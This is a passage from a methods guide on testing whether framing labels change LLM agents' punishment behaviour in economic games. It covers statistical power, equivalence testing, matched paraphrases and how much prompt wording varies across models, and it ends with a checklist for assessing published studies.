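A gap that isn't statistically significant may be small, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. Kaplan gives the rule that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. The test in the worked example could reliably detect a label effect of about 15 points but would often miss one of 8 points.

Wang and Zhang single out DeepSeek as the family least sensitive to framing, because its share of B answers rose only from 25% to 35% (*p* = .32). This result is based on three models. Even if all their answers were independent, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about −6 to 26 points, so the effect could have been substantial.

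To support a claim of "no effect", a tester has to choose a margin, say 5 points either way, and show that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. This is an equivalence test. It uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, one against an effect above 5 points and one against an effect below −5, each at the usual 5% level. With a spread of 12 points between paraphrases, the half-width of the interval is

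1.645 × 12 × √(2/*P*),

which falls below 5 only when *P* is at least 32. That is the bare minimum, because it works only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero. If the observed difference is 2 points, the tester needs 87 paraphrases per label. To have an 80% chance of passing when the label truly has no effect, the tester needs about 99.

Matched paraphrases reduce these numbers. The tester writes one set of texts and runs each text under both labels, rather than writing a separate set for each label. A text that makes the agent unusually harsh then raises both rates, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. If the two rates have a correlation of *r* across texts, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the minimum falls from 32 to 16 texts, and the number for an 80% chance falls from 99 to 50. In the worked example, matching would cut the standard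 error from 5.4 to 3.8 points. The correlation can't reach 1 with a limited number of samples, because sampling noise in one rate is independent of noise in the other. With 40 samples, it can reach at most about two-thirds, which would make the minimum 11 texts.

With matched texts, the logistic model needs a second random effect that lets the label's effect vary between texts. Without it, the model fits the same label effect to every text, and the standard error is again too small.

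These plans depend on the 12-point spread, which a tester has to estimate from a pilot. A pilot with 10 paraphrases per label gives only a rough estimate. If it shows a spread of 12 points, the true spread could be anywhere from about 9 to 18, and the minimum of 32 could be anywhere from 18 to nearly 70. Planning for the upper part of that range is safer.

The tester should set the margin in advance, based on the purpose of the test. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference for "no effect", but says he didn't fix it before taking the measurements. He also reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so readers can apply their own margin.

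He also ran a null test, in which the same model answered the same questions twice, so the difference should have been zero. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons on one set of questions, about as often as expected by chance. A harder version would be more useful for a punishment test. The tester could split the "deduct" paraphrases randomly into two halves and compare their rates as if they were two labels. If the analysis often finds a "label effect" between the halves, its standard errors are too small.

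### How much paraphrases really differ

The spread between paraphrases depends heavily on the task. In Messing's safety benchmark, in which models graded other models' answers, the wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall result. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 creative prompts 100 times each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they contained. Their prompts may have differed by more than paraphrases do, but the results show that sensitivity to the prompt can depend on the measure, so a tester can't assume that punishment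 rate and severity need the same number of paraphrases.

In games, small changes of wording seem to matter more. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the pull of a pre-filled number depends more on the sentence introducing it than on the choice of model. The figures below show this pull for four of their seven models in the shared-resource game, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum).

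| Model | "pre-selected for you" | "has been pre-filled" | "shown by default" | "the system suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The published figures don't support the claim that wording matters more than the model. In this game, the averages of the seven models have a standard deviation of 0.18, and so do the averages of the four wordings. In the contribution game, the models differ about twice as much as the wordings (0.25 against 0.12), and the pre-filled number didn't affect Gemma's choices under any wording.

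The interaction between wording and model is better supported. Changing the sentence raised Qwen's result from 0.00 to 0.90 but barely changed GPT-5.4 mini's. The researchers argue that a result from a single fixed prompt describes the combination of that prompt and that model, and the table supports this. A tester therefore can't assume that results will vary across paraphrases as much as they did for another model, and should run the pilot on every model in the study.

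### A checklist for judging a published result

- *Measure.* Does the study report how often agents paid to punish, how severely they punished, or only how much they contributed?
- *Models.* Does it name the exact versions, the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting?
- *Prompts.* Are the full texts available? Check that only the label changes, that each version states the loss, and that the alternative has the same name in both.
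- *Hints.* Does the prompt call some divisions unfair, describe a character who cares about justice, or ask about feelings before the choice?
- *Comprehension.* Could the model state the payoffs correctly under every label?
- *Fair divisions.* Did the agent also face equal splits?
- *Room to move.* Are the rates far enough from 0% and 100% for a label to change them in either direction?
- *Paraphrases.* How many were there per label? With one, the study compares two texts. With three, only a very large gap means much.
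- *Option order.* Did the researchers balance it, along with any letters that name the options?
- *Standard errors.* Do they treat the paraphrase as the unit? If the sample size is the total number of runs, the interval is probably too narrow.
- *Missing answers.* Are refusals and unparsed answers counted separately for each label, and does the result survive the least favourable assumption about them?
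- *"No effect".* Is there an interval and a margin behind the claim, or just a *p*-value above .05?
- *Interactions.* If the paper claims that a word makes an agent more or less sensitive to unfairness, is the claim in log-odds or percentage points, and does it hold on both scales?
- *Planning.* Did the researchers fix the main comparison beforehand, and do they report every label and prompt that they tried?
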